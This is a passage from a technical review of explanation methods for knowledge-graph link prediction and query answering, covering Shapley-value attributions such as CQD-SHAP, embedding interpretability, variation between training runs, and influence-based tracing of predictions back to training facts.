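The atom with the highest value isn't always the one whose link is missing. One 2p query from FB15k-237+H is for films distributed by subsidiaries of Time Warner. *The Animatrix* is a hard answer, reached through Warner Home Video. The graph includes the link between Warner Home Video and the film, but not the one between Time Warner and Warner Home Video. The film ranks 9,811th with look-up alone and 14th with prediction alone.

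The distribution atom has a value of +9,963 and the subsidiary atom has a value of −166, even though the subsidiary link is the one the graph lacks. Abbasi and Heindorf trace this to the predictor's top ten predictions for subsidiaries of Time Warner. All ten are companies that the graph already records as subsidiaries, such as HBO, and none has a stored link to *The Animatrix*. The predictor therefore has to supply a distribution link between one of them and the film.

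If CQD keeps only those ten companies, as it does with Abbasi and Heindorf's default beam, the film can't have reached 14th place through Warner Home Video. CQD must have reached this correct answer through another company, much as it reached the right organisations for Aquinas through the wrong country. The Shapley values are faithful to how CQD reached the answer, since they credit the atom where it used a prediction. But a curator who used the top atom to find the missing fact would look in the wrong place.

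The sizes of these two values are less trustworthy. Abbasi and Heindorf define an answer's rank as one plus the number of remaining candidates with a strictly higher score. Under look-up alone, no remaining candidate should score higher than *The Animatrix*, because only films with a complete stored path could, and the ranking leaves those out as easy answers. The film should therefore rank first by this definition, tied with nearly everything else in the graph. The published rank of 9,811 appears to be its position within that tie, and the paper gives no rule for ordering tied entities. Placing the film in the middle of the 14,192 remaining candidates would give a rank of about 7,100.

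The −166 may also come from ties. The two published values imply that the film ranks 10,130th or lower when only the subsidiary atom is predicted, at least 319 places below its rank with look-up alone. This drop contributes at least −159.5 to the value. But the film has no stored path from the ten companies in either run, so its score should be near zero and tied with others both times. The film may therefore only have moved within a group of equal scores, although Abbasi and Heindorf suggest that prediction slightly harmed this atom by favouring false candidates.

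Weller's example is more robust. If he ranked first under look-up alone, as the written definition implies, his values would be +96 for piano and −156 for rock, but their signs and the difference of 252 between them would stay the same.

### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Abbasi and Heindorf used two tests adapted from Kelpie to check whether the atom with the highest Shapley value matters. The necessity test starts with every atom predicted, switches the top atom to look-up and measures how far MRR falls. The sufficiency test starts with every atom looked up, switches the top atom to prediction and measures how far MRR rises.

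The experiments compared CQD-SHAP with four simpler ways of picking an atom. Three pick at random: one from all the atoms, one from those next to an anchor, and one from those next to the target. The fourth is score-based and picks the atom whose link has the lowest score on the path to the answer, assuming that low scores usually belong to missing links. For atoms joined by "or", it picks the one with the highest score instead.

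The table gives the changes in MRR, in points out of 100, that the first version of the paper reports for FB15k-237. The paper's necessity test covers only hard answers that CQD ranked first, so each starts at 100.

| Query shape | Necessity: random | Necessity: score-based | Necessity: CQD-SHAP | Sufficiency: random | Sufficiency: score-based | Sufficiency: CQD-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
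| 2p | −37.7 | −55.1 | −68.5 | +20.7 | +24.6 | +31.8 |
| 3p | −30.0 | −55.3 | −66.5 | +13.8 | +18.8 | +27.4 |
| 2i | −50.2 | −78.2 | −93.1 | +20.7 | +34.7 | +42.9 |
| 3i | −34.4 | −67.1 | −94.5 | +29.5 | +16.1 | +49.9 |
| pi | −33.0 | −58.7 | −78.8 | +12.4 | +23.0 | +31.1 |
| ip | −34.6 | −65.5 | −85.7 | +9.9 | +15.5 | +22.7 |
| 2u | −65.3 | −99.9 | −99.9 | +17.7 | +34.8 | +34.8 |
| up | −57.8 | −79.4 | −95.0 | +11.9 | +20.5 | +20.5 |

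CQD-SHAP usually finds an atom that the top-ranked answers depend on. On 3i queries, switching that atom to look-up moved 99.4% of the answers out of first place. The effect is weaker for chains, where the predictor can often find another route through the remaining atoms. In an intersection, the answer itself has to meet every condition, so one score near zero brings the product of the scores close to zero.

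Predicting the top atom alone helps less, partly because other candidates benefit from the same prediction. Weller's rank is best when the system predicts only the atom that needs it, but 32 candidates still outrank him. The same happens with union queries, many of which combine unrelated kinds of entity, such as athletes and cities, so an answer depends on one branch. The answer drops far down the list without prediction on that branch, but other predicted athletes may still outrank it when the branch is predicted. Another reason is that when an answer has two missing links, predicting only one leaves the other with a score near zero.

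The necessity test starts from CQD's successes, while the sufficiency test includes many answers that CQD can't rank first even when it predicts every atom. On average, a 2p query has 19.7 hard answers, and CQD ranks only 2.7 of them first. A rise of 31.8 points may therefore be close to the most that any single atom could produce.

The revised paper averages both tests over all hard answers and adds the harder benchmarks, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H. Abbasi and Heindorf report that CQD-SHAP is consistently effective on all four datasets. For queries with two atoms, however, the revised tests are really one test. Let M be the MRR with the atoms in brackets predicted. If a method picks atom a, the change is M(b) − M(a, b) in the necessity test and M(a) − M(none) in the sufficiency test. Added together, these give

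M(a) + M(b) − M(a, b) − M(none),

which is the same if the method picks b. On the 2p queries of FB15k-237, the sum is about 16.57 points for every method. A method that does better on one test must do better on the other by the same amount, so success on both isn't independent confirmation.

### The baseline that is missing

The necessity test reruns the query with one atom looked up and the rest predicted. That rerun also supplies one of the terms in the Shapley formula, so CQD-SHAP's scores already use the result that the test measures, while none of the baselines use it. Abbasi and Heindorf don't include leave-one-out, an obvious competitor that would switch each atom to look-up in turn and pick the one whose switch lowers the answer's rank most.

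No method can beat leave-one-out on the necessity test, because leave-one-out by construction picks the most damaging switch for every answer. With two atoms, CQD-SHAP always matches it, because φ(a) − φ(b) = v({a}) − v({b}) and the leave-one-out effects of a and b differ by the same amount. In Weller's case, leave-one-out gives piano 285 − 61 = 224 and rock 33 − 61 = −28. The difference is again 252, and both methods rank piano first. The results for 2p, 2i and 2u therefore show that rerunning a query is better than guessing from its scores, but they don't show that Shapley values choose the top atom better than leave-one-out does.

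In a query with three atoms, the atom with the highest Shapley value isn't always the best single one to predict. In the first version's sufficiency test on up queries from FB15k-237, picking the atom next to the target raised MRR by 21.4 points, while CQD-SHAP's choice raised it by 20.5.

Shapley values have an advantage when atoms can replace each other. Suppose an answer to an "or" query moves from 100th place to first if the system predicts either atom. Leave-one-out gives both atoms zero, because the answer stays first as long as one of them is predicted. The Shapley values are 49.5 each, and they always add up to the total change, which here is 99 places. Leave-one-out effects don't always do so, and in Weller's case they add up to 196, although his rank changed by only −5.

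### Which question the values answer

CQD-SHAP compares prediction with look-up, so a low value doesn't mean a condition was unimportant. The rock condition rules out most pianists, and Weller wouldn't be an answer without it. Its value is negative because a look-up applies it better than the predictor does. The piano condition's value of +123.5 also doesn't explain why the predictor connected Weller with the piano.

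A real user also couldn't compute the published values exactly, because the procedure removes the query's other 21 hard answers before ranking Weller, and only someone with the test graph can identify them. If they stayed in, each of his ranks could be up to 21 places lower and each Shapley value could shift by up to 21, which isn't enough to change either sign. But ip queries on FB15k-237 have 69.5 hard answers on average, so without the filter, a value of 20 or 30 for one of those queries might change sign.

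The payoff is also a design choice. CQD-SHAP counts the places an answer moves in the ranking, so a move from 9,811th to 14th is worth 9,797 and a move from 14th to first is worth 13. Reciprocal rank would value the same moves at 0.07 and 0.93. Most users would notice the second move more. Abbasi and Heindorf say the game could be designed differently, and they suggest looking for the most influential stored triples as a further step.

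Database researchers have also treated parts of a query as players. In one case from *The Importance of Parameters in Database Queries* (2024), the players are filters, and their values explain why a possible answer is missing. If k filters each exclude the answer, each of them gets a value of 1/k, and the other filters get 0. These values measure the effect of the conditions themselves, whereas CQD-SHAP keeps every condition in place and changes only how the system evaluates it.

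### Stored facts as players

Most Shapley methods for databases give credit to stored facts instead. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2021) treats a yes-or-no query as a game in which a set of facts earns 1 if it makes the query true and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst can also mark some facts as given, so they are always present and receive no credit.

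In one of their examples, the query is whether a path leads from a to b in a graph with six edges. Edge e1 connects them directly, e2 and e3 form a second route, and e4, e5 and e6 form a third. Deleting any one edge leaves at least two routes intact, so leave-one-out gives every edge a score of zero. The Shapley values are 35/60 for e1, 8/60 each for e2 and e3, and 3/60 each for e4, e5 and e6. They add up to 1, and edges on shorter routes get more credit.

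These values are much harder to compute than CQD-SHAP's because a database may have millions of players instead of four. Livshits and colleagues prove that, for queries that join conditions with "and" and use no relation twice, the exact calculation either takes polynomial time or is intractable, depending on the query's structure. The smallest intractable query has the form R(x) ∧ S(x, y) ∧ T(y). A 3p chain with its anchor and answer fixed has this form, so even a common benchmark query can be intractable.

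Many practical cases are easier than this worst case suggests. In *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering*, Deutch, Frost and colleagues (2021) start by recording which combinations of facts support an answer. Their exact method, which works from that record, finished within 2.5 seconds for 98.67% of answers on a film database and 83.83% on a standard business benchmark. It ran out of memory on most of the rest, so they added a fast approximation that ranks facts by importance without computing their exact values. In *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025) report a further speed-up of up to 1,000 times.

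Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies his four axioms, including the rule that the shares add up to the total, and this is a common argument for using it. But *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) points out that the axioms apply only after someone has chosen the players and the payoff. It argues that, with the usual payoff of 0 or 1, only two of the axioms are clearly desirable for explaining query answers. It proposes a family of alternatives based on minimal supports, which are sets of facts that make the query true and contain no unnecessary facts.

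In the path example, the minimal supports are the three routes. If the payoff is the number of complete routes, each route is worth 1, split equally among its edges. The direct edge e1 then gets 1, e2 and e3 get 1/2 each, and the other three get 1/3 each. This makes e1 worth twice as much as e2, compared with more than four times as much under the usual payoff. Both sets of numbers are Shapley values, so using Shapley values doesn't by itself determine how much credit a fact deserves. Shapley values are also easier to compute with these alternative payoffs, with polynomial-time algorithms for any fixed query built from "and", "or" and "there exists". Most work still uses the 0-or-1 payoff, according to *Responsibility Measures for Conjunctive Queries with Negation* (2026).

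With that payoff, every fact gets zero for a hard answer to a query without negation. The stored facts together don't support the answer, so no subset of them does either. An ontology, a set of general rules that adds knowledge to a database, can supply some of the missing facts. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, in *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering*, use the example of a chicken dish that counts as a "land-sea" recipe because it contains both meat and crayfish. The database doesn't list crayfish as fish-based, but under the rules, crustaceans are seafood and seafood is fish-based.

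Bienvenu and colleagues take the rules as given and divide the credit among four ingredient links. The link to the meat gets 14/24, because the recipe can't qualify without it. The direct link to crayfish gets 6/24. The two links that lead to crayfish through a sauce get 2/24 each, because they work only as a pair. A stored fact can get credit for a conclusion that isn't in the database, because the rules connect the two.

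A link predictor also goes beyond the stored facts, but it has no written rules that connect a training fact to a prediction. Measuring one fact's contribution directly would mean deleting it, retraining the predictor and checking whether the answer's rank changes. Doing this for every fact in FB15k-237 would take hundreds of thousands of retrainings, and a Shapley calculation would also have to cover sets of facts.

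## Why a link predictor's score is hard to read

CQD-SHAP can attribute a change in Paul Weller's rank to the piano atom. The link predictor computes that atom's score from three vectors of learned numbers, which represent Weller, the relation and the piano. A user could check this one-line calculation by hand, but nobody assigned the numbers a meaning. Retraining the same model can change both the numbers and the answer.

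### Three scoring formulas

Let h, r and t be the vectors of a triple's subject, relation and object, and let hᵢ be the number in position i of h. Three widely used link predictors score the triple as follows:

- TransE: −‖h + r − t‖
- DistMult: Σᵢ hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ
- ComplEx: the real part of Σᵢ hᵢ · rᵢ · conj(tᵢ)

TransE represents a relation as a displacement vector. As Jain, Domingues and colleagues explain in *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, adding this vector to the subject's should give a point near the object's. The distance between the two points can be Euclidean or a sum of absolute differences. TransE struggles when one subject has many objects for the same relation. For example, all of an actor's films should lie near the same point.

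DistMult multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the results. Swapping h and t changes nothing, so "Hinton works at the University of Toronto" gets the same score as "the University of Toronto works at Hinton". *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this assumption of symmetry "clearly unrealistic", although DistMult does well on the usual tests. An older model, RESCAL, gives each relation a full matrix, so any number in h can interact with any number in t. *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models* (2017) describes DistMult as RESCAL with only the diagonal of that matrix. This restriction can help when a relation has few examples. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), DistMult beat the full-matrix version on data from Freebase.

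ComplEx uses complex numbers. The function conj flips the sign of the imaginary part and applies only to the object, so swapping the subject and object can change the score. With one dimension and the values h = 1, r = i and t = i, the score is 1 · i · (−i) = 1. After the swap, it is i · i · 1 = −1. CQD's published results rely on ComplEx, but DistMult is easier to follow and raises most of the same difficulties.

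### What a dimension means

Here is a DistMult score for (Weller, plays, piano), using invented vectors of three numbers, with the violin as a competing answer.

| Dimension | Weller | plays | piano | Term for piano | violin | Term for violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
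| Total | | | | 1.7 | | 0.8 |

The piano's score splits exactly into 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3, but a user learns nothing about music from knowing that dimension 1 contributed 1.0. Although the piano and the violin have the same value in that dimension, the user can't conclude that it stands for being an instrument, because nothing in training ties it to that idea and a country could have the same value.

The largest term also doesn't decide the ranking. The piano beats the violin by 0.9, with 0.7 from dimension 2, 0.2 from dimension 3 and nothing from dimension 1. The total of 1.7 isn't a probability either. Scores are hard to compare across relations, and Zhu, Potyka and colleagues warn in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* that a lower-ranked answer isn't necessarily less likely to be true.

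In practice, vectors have hundreds of dimensions. *Duality-Induced Regularizer for Semantic Matching Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) reports that few of the numbers are exactly zero after training, although many contribute little to a score. The paper sets the smallest ones to zero to save storage, which leaves fewer terms in the score but doesn't explain what any of them represents.

Some of the numbers are arbitrary in a stronger sense, because certain changes to the vectors leave every score the same. In DistMult, one can multiply the number in position i of every entity by c and divide the matching number of every relation by c²:

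(c · hᵢ) · (rᵢ / c²) · (c · tᵢ) = hᵢ · rᵢ · tᵢ.

With c = 2, the first numbers for Weller, "plays" and the piano become 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, and their product is still 1.0. With c = −1, every entity's first number changes sign, so even "positive on dimension 1" has no fixed meaning. Reordering the dimensions the same way in every vector also leaves the score unchanged, since it only changes the order in which the terms are added.

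TransE with Euclidean distance allows more. If Q is a rotation applied to all the vectors, then

‖Qh + Qr − Qt‖ = ‖Q(h + r − t)‖ = ‖h + r − t‖,

because a rotation doesn't change lengths. Suppose h + r misses t by (3, 4), which is a distance of 5. Of the squared distance of 25, dimension 1 accounts for 9 and dimension 2 for 16. A suitable rotation turns the miss into (5, 0), and now dimension 1 accounts for all of it, although no prediction has changed. (With absolute differences, the two misses have sizes 7 and 5, so a rotation generally does change the scores.) In RESCAL, any invertible mixing of the entity dimensions is harmless if the relation matrices change to match. In ComplEx, one can turn an entity dimension through any angle in the complex plane, as long as every entity turns by the same angle, so the real and imaginary parts have no separate meaning.

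DistMult's dimensions are less arbitrary than TransE's. Rescaling changes the numbers but not the terms, so the split into 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 survives it. A stronger result comes from viewing all the scores as a three-way table of subjects, relations and objects, which DistMult builds from one simple product per dimension. A theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 gives conditions under which such a construction is unique, apart from rescaling and reordering. For DistMult, two conditions are enough:

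- no dimension's column of entity numbers is a weighted sum of the other columns;
- no two dimensions have relation numbers in the same proportions.

A model with thousands of entities and a few hundred dimensions will usually meet both conditions. Two such models of the same size that produce identical scores must then have the same dimensions, up to order and scale. But training doesn't determine every score, so two training runs can end with different tables and different dimensions. Even a uniquely determined dimension could be hard to read, because it could mix "plays an instrument" with "born in England".

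### How one training fact moves every entity

Training starts with random vectors and adjusts them so that stored triples score higher than competing ones. Chen, Mishra and colleagues (2022) write out one such adjustment for DistMult in *ReFactor GNNs*. Suppose the graph records that Weller plays the guitar, and the only candidate instruments are the guitar, the piano and the violin. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number.

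1. The program scores each candidate as the object of (Weller, plays, ?) and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.6 for the guitar, 0.3 for the piano and 0.1 for the violin.
2. It moves the guitar's vector in the direction of plays ⊙ Weller, in proportion to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
3. It moves the other two vectors in the opposite direction, in proportion to 0.3 for the piano and 0.1 for the violin.
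4. It adds a multiple of plays ⊙ guitar to Weller's vector and subtracts the same multiple of the average of plays ⊙ u over all candidates u, weighted by their probabilities.

The relation's vector changes too. In FB15k-237, all of the more than 14,500 entities are candidates, so one pass through the 272,115 training triples makes nearly 4 billion small changes to entity vectors. To save time, many programs instead compare each true triple with a random sample of false ones. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) used 500 false triples for each true one in *Link Prediction or Perdition*.

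Step 3 lowers the score of (Weller, plays, piano), a true fact missing from the graph, because the procedure can't distinguish missing facts from false ones. If the finished model still ranks the piano highly for Weller, other adjustments must have outweighed this one, perhaps those for people who are listed in the graph as pianists and have vectors similar to Weller's.

Chen and colleagues prove that these adjustments are a form of message passing, the process by which graph neural networks such as GNN-QE spread information. Each full round updates every entity's vector using the sum of the messages from its neighbours, minus a correction that depends on the rest of the graph. After one round, the guitar's vector has influenced Weller's. After two, so have the vectors of other guitarists, which changed the guitar's vector in the first round. After t rounds, messages have carried the influence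 of facts up to t links away, and the correction spreads influence even between entities that no path connects.

Weller's final vector is his random starting vector plus the sum of all these changes. Nobody can tell from the final vector alone how much each fact contributed, partly because the size of each change depended on the changes before it. Methods that attribute a prediction to particular training facts have to estimate those contributions another way.

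Chen and colleagues propose ReFactor GNNs, which limit how far messages travel by regularly discarding the accumulated entity vectors and rebuilding them with a fixed number of rounds of message passing. On entities seen in training, these models were about as accurate as ordinary factorisation models. Each prediction depends on a smaller neighbourhood of links, though the correction still brings in other entities.

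### What the vectors capture

A link predictor's answers should at least be the right kind of thing. If the question is someone's nationality, the top answers should be countries. *Sem@K* (Hubert and Brun, 2023) measures this as the share of the top K predictions that have a suitable type, whether or not they are correct. Suppose one model ranks France, Spain and then the correct answer, Italy, while another ranks Italy first, followed by a film and a football club. The second model has the better Hits@1, but its Sem@3 is 33%, compared with 100% for the first.

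Hubert and Brun found that some models predict entities of the right type more often than others, but that this doesn't indicate how well they rank the correct entity. Good ranking scores are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what kind of entity a relation requires. Lower-ranked predictions matter more in query answering than in an ordinary ranking test. CQD-Beam, for example, passes its top k candidates to the next step, so a film wrongly ranked among the top countries can become an intermediate entity.

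Entities of the same type also don't reliably have similar vectors. Jain et al. (2021) questioned the common belief that embeddings capture meaning this way. Jain and colleagues summarize the earlier result as showing that entities clustered consistently by type only for the most basic types, such as people and organisations. A user who lists the nearest entities to understand Weller's vector may therefore find that they have little in common with him.

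### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining a model with a different random seed changes the starting vectors, the order of the training triples and the sample of false triples. This barely changes overall accuracy, but it does change individual predictions. In *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) retrained the best version of each of six predictors with other seeds. For each, they kept about ten models whose Hits@10 was within one percentage point of the original's. They counted a conflict when one model ranked the correct entity in the top ten and another didn't.

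The table gives the percentage of test queries with conflicts on FB15k-237. RotatE is a predictor that represents relations as rotations.

| Predictor | Conflict with at least one model | Conflict with the most different model | Conflict with at least one model, after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 38.5 | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| RESCAL | 37.5 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| DistMult | 32.0 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| ComplEx | 30.8 | 11.6 | 8.2 |
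| RotatE | 16.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 |

Conflicts with at least one model affected 8% to 39% of queries across FB15k-237 and WN18RR, a graph of word meanings. Adding models can raise this figure but not lower it. The second column, which ranges from 3.4% to 14.5% over both graphs, is more relevant to someone replacing one model with another. Conflicts were more common for relations with few recorded facts (a rank correlation of −0.35) and slightly more common for rare entities (−0.11).

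The last column shows the effect of range voting, which rescales each model's scores for a query to between −1 and 1 and adds them. It reduced the first kind of conflict by 66% to 78%, but each combined model needed ten training runs. Voting makes predictions more dependable, but the scores are harder to read because each one combines ten models that have their own dimensions.

Méroué and colleagues compared the top-ten lists from different training runs, including the entities that the benchmark counts as wrong. On FB15k-237, two runs of RotatE shared 4.3 of their top ten entities on average. For nearly a quarter of queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and only 54 of 40,932 queries had the same ten entities in every run. Changing the starting vectors, the order of the triples or the false triples alone caused about as much disagreement as changing everything together.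 Running the same program with the same seeds on a different graphics processor also caused about as much.

This result qualifies a remark by Chen and colleagues that an entity's starting vector has no major role in the final model. The remark may be true of overall accuracy, which hardly varied between runs, but it is not true of individual predictions.

The studies disagree about TransE. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, it had the most conflicts on FB15k-237, and they suspect this is because it cannot represent symmetric relations. In the test by Méroué and colleagues, it was the most stable model, with nearly eight of ten predictions shared. The two groups tuned their models separately and counted different things, and either could explain why their results differ.

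The vectors also differ between runs. In two runs of DistMult on FB15k-237, an entity shared on average only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours. Some of this difference could be harmless, since stretching one dimension changes which entities are close without changing any DistMult score. The disagreement between predictions, however, means the runs have learned different scores, because rotating, rescaling or reordering the vectors in the permitted ways leaves every ranking the same.

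In a later paper, *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) asked how much accuracy would improve if someone could pick the best run for each query. Twenty runs of DistMult on FB15k-237 had an average MRR of 34, and choosing the best run for each query raised it to 46. For ComplEx, the figure rose from 35 to 46. They interpret this as evidence that the runs capture complementary knowledge, but part of the gain could be luck. If the correct entity landed in first or second place at random in each run, the average reciprocal rank would be 0.75, but the best of twenty runs would almost certainly have it first. For about a third of queries, no run of any of the twelve models they tested ranked a correct answer first, so some failures don't depend on the seed.

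These experiments cover single links, and none measures how often a witness in a longer query changes. It could change, though, because CQD with a beam of ten continues from only ten candidates, and two equally accurate predictors may supply different ones. An explanation that names a protein could therefore be faithful to the predictor that produced it and still depend on the random seed.

### The search for readable features

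Researchers have tried to make the dimensions readable since at least 2017. *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) adds a term to the training objective that uses how often entities occur together in text to encourage each dimension to represent a coherent group. *Finding Interpretable Concept Spaces in Node Embeddings using Knowledge Bases* (2019) leaves the trained vectors unchanged and looks for parts of the space that match concepts in an existing taxonomy, using vectors trained on a graph from Wikipedia. *Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* sorts relations into three types and derives from the theory of word embeddings what each type's representation should look like.

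Jain and colleagues propose InterpretE, which builds new vectors whose dimensions have names from the start. A user chooses aspects of the entities, such as a person's birthplace or a scientist's awards. InterpretE then trains a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to recognize those aspects from an existing embedding, and uses the results to form the new vectors. In the paper's tests, entities that shared the chosen aspects clustered better than in the original embeddings. Till Mossakowski, who reviewed the paper for its journal, noted that InterpretE beat the TransE, ConvE and RESCAL embeddings it started from. However, someone has to select the aspects by hand. In slides on the method, Jain leaves more datasets and the scalability of the support vector machine to future work.

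InterpretE's vectors are meant for tasks such as comparing entities, not for link prediction, so they don't explain the original model's scores. Recognizing an aspect in a vector shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model used it in a prediction. Suppose a fourth dimension in the DistMult example recorded birthplace perfectly, and the relation "plays" had a zero in that dimension. A classifier could read Weller's birthplace from his vector, but the fourth term of the score would be zero for every instrument.

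Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models, don't require anyone to choose the features in advance. The network turns a vector x into a longer list of features z and then reconstructs x from z, while a penalty keeps most features at zero (*Position*, 2025). A feature counts as interpretable if its value tracks whether a single concept is present. Researchers hope that a dense vector mixes more features than it has dimensions, and that the longer list separates them. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) applies the method to vectors for searching text, but there seems to be no comparable published study of knowledge graph embeddings.

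DistMult's formula suggests what such a study could offer. If Weller's vector is approximately a sum of feature directions dₖ with strengths zₖ, and the piano's is a sum of the same directions with strengths yₖ, then the score is approximately

Σₖ Σₗ zₖ · yₗ · ⟨dₖ, r, dₗ⟩,

where ⟨dₖ, r, dₗ⟩ is the DistMult score of two feature directions. Each term now pairs a feature of Weller with a feature of the piano, such as "rock musician" with "keyboard instrument", if the features turn out to be that clear. With ten active features for each entity, there would be 100 terms. To check that a pair mattered, a researcher could remove one feature from Weller's vector and see whether the piano falls in the ranking. The part of each vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct would remain unexplained, and it could be enough to change the order of two close candidates. The researcher would also need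 to repeat the analysis on several training runs, because a feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the seed more than the graph.

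## Tracing a predicted link to the training facts behind it

People can read the stored facts that shaped a link predictor's vectors, even though they can't read the vectors themselves. The most direct test of a fact's influence is to delete it and retrain the predictor. Suppose a predictor ranks the piano first for (Weller, plays, ?). If the piano falls to tenth after retraining without the stored fact that Weller plays the guitar, that fact helped produce the prediction.

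Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020), in *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, write the influence of a training fact x on a prediction d as

f(w; d) − f(w₋ₓ; d),

where f is the score or probability of the prediction, w stands for the parameters after training on all the facts, and w₋ₓ for the parameters after training on all of them except x. One training run on FB15k-237 took them about 15 minutes. Repeating it for each of some 270,000 facts would take 7.7 years on one graphics processor. (They write "over 2 months", which doesn't fit their own figures.) Testing every pair of facts would take about 37 billion runs.

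Testing the effect of deleting a piece of evidence takes little compute when the evidence is an input to the model. The model in *Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2023) predicts a relation between two entities from the embeddings of the aspects they share, so a program can leave out one aspect, or use only one, and predict again. DistMult and ComplEx take only trained vectors as input, so researchers have to estimate how deleting a fact would have changed the prediction.

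### Estimating the effect of a deletion

CRIAGE, which Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, introduced, makes the problem small enough to solve by assuming that a deletion moves only one vector. To explain a triple (h, r, t), it considers only training facts with the same object t, and it estimates how t's vector would move without each of them:

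1. Write the score as z · t, where z combines the subject and the relation (in DistMult, z = h ⊙ r). A training fact (h′, r′, t) has its own combined vector z′.
2. At the end of training, the pulls of all the facts on t's vector balance. Deleting (h′, r′, t) takes away a pull of (1 − p) · z′, where p is the probability that the predictor gives this fact.
3. The vector then moves until the remaining pulls balance. Leaving out a small correction, it moves by −(1 − p) · H⁻¹z′. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss and measures how firmly t's facts hold its vector in place.
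4. The score of the prediction therefore changes by about −(1 − p) · z · H⁻¹z′.

In one dimension, with the invented values z = 2, z′ = 1.5, p = 0.8 and H = 3, deleting the fact lowers the score by 0.2. If t had few facts and H were only 0.6, the same deletion would lower the score by 1.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked these estimates against retraining on two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104 entities), with vectors of ten numbers. For ten predictions on each graph, they deleted the neighbouring facts one at a time and ranked them by their true effect. CRIAGE's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one on Nations and 0.99 on Kinship, while ranking the facts by their own scores gave correlations near zero. But CRIAGE can only explain the prediction that Weller plays the piano by pointing to other facts about the piano, such as another pianist, so it can't return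 the fact that he plays the guitar.

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, let every vector move. The estimate is

g(d) · H⁻¹g(x),

where g is the gradient, a list of how much a triple pushes each parameter during training, and H now covers all parameters. For FB15k-237 with vectors of 200 numbers, H would have almost 9 trillion entries. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, avoid storing it by estimating the product of H⁻¹ and g(d) from samples. They also tested two simpler measures. Gradient similarity drops H and compares g(d) with g(x) directly. The other measure ignores training altogether and compares the terms that add up to the two scores. In the invented DistMult example with three dimensions, the terms for Weller and the piano were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, and those for Weller and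 the violin were 1.0, −0.3 and 0.1. The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0.78, so a stored violin fact would count as fairly influential.

Gradient Rollback, a method by Lawrence and colleagues, keeps a running total for each fact of the changes it makes during training to the vectors of its subject, relation and object. To estimate the effect of deleting the guitar fact, the program subtracts that fact's total changes from the vectors for Weller and "plays" and recomputes the piano's score. This leaves out indirect effects, because the guitar fact also influenced later changes that were recorded under other facts. The records also take up space. FB15k-237 needs three vectors for each of 272,115 facts, about 55 times as many vectors as the model itself has.

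Lawrence and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on training, the expected error of Gradient Rollback's estimate is below a known limit on how much a model's output can change when one training fact is missing. But a method that always predicted "no change" would never be wrong by more than that limit, so the theorem doesn't show that Gradient Rollback is more accurate than this trivial prediction.

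### Checking the estimates by retraining

Lawrence and colleagues also tested their method on 100 queries from FB15k-237 by deleting the fact it selected and retraining with the same random seeds and false triples. With DistMult, the top answer changed in 38% of cases, compared with 35% when they deleted a random fact that shared an entity or the relation with the prediction. With ComplEx, the figures were 65% and 69%. On 100 queries, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

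Other results were better. The chosen deletion lowered the probability of DistMult's top answer in 77% of cases, compared with 59% for a random deletion. Deleting every fact that the method marked as helpful, about 2,900 per prediction, changed the top answer 85% of the time, compared with 59% when the same number of random neighbours were deleted. However, 2,900 facts are too many for a user to realistically read as an explanation.

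Bhardwaj and colleagues compared more methods on 100 test triples that each predictor had ranked first, so MRR started at 100. For each triple, a method chose one fact to delete that shared the triple's subject or object. The table gives MRR after deletion and retraining, so lower values mean the deletion did more damage. ConvE is a predictor with additional neural network layers.

| Deleted fact | WN18RR: DistMult | WN18RR: ConvE | FB15k-237: DistMult | FB15k-237: ConvE |
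|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole graph | 97 | 99 | 68 | 63 |
| Random, sharing an entity | 87 | 82 | 66 | 62 |
| Gradient Rollback | 95 | 95 | 68 | 62 |
| CRIAGE | 73 | failed | 62 | failed |
| Most similar score terms (cosine) | 25 | 87 | 56 | 55 |
| Most similar gradients (cosine) | 29 | 20 | 58 | 57 |
| Influence function | 28 | 22 | 60 | 58 |

For DistMult, comparing score terms did at least as well as the influence function, which takes far more computation. But for ConvE on WN18RR, the simplest measure did no better than picking a random neighbour. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because ConvE's extra layers separate its score terms from the embeddings. Comparing gradients worked in all four columns, so the matrix H, the part of an influence function that takes the most computation, added little.

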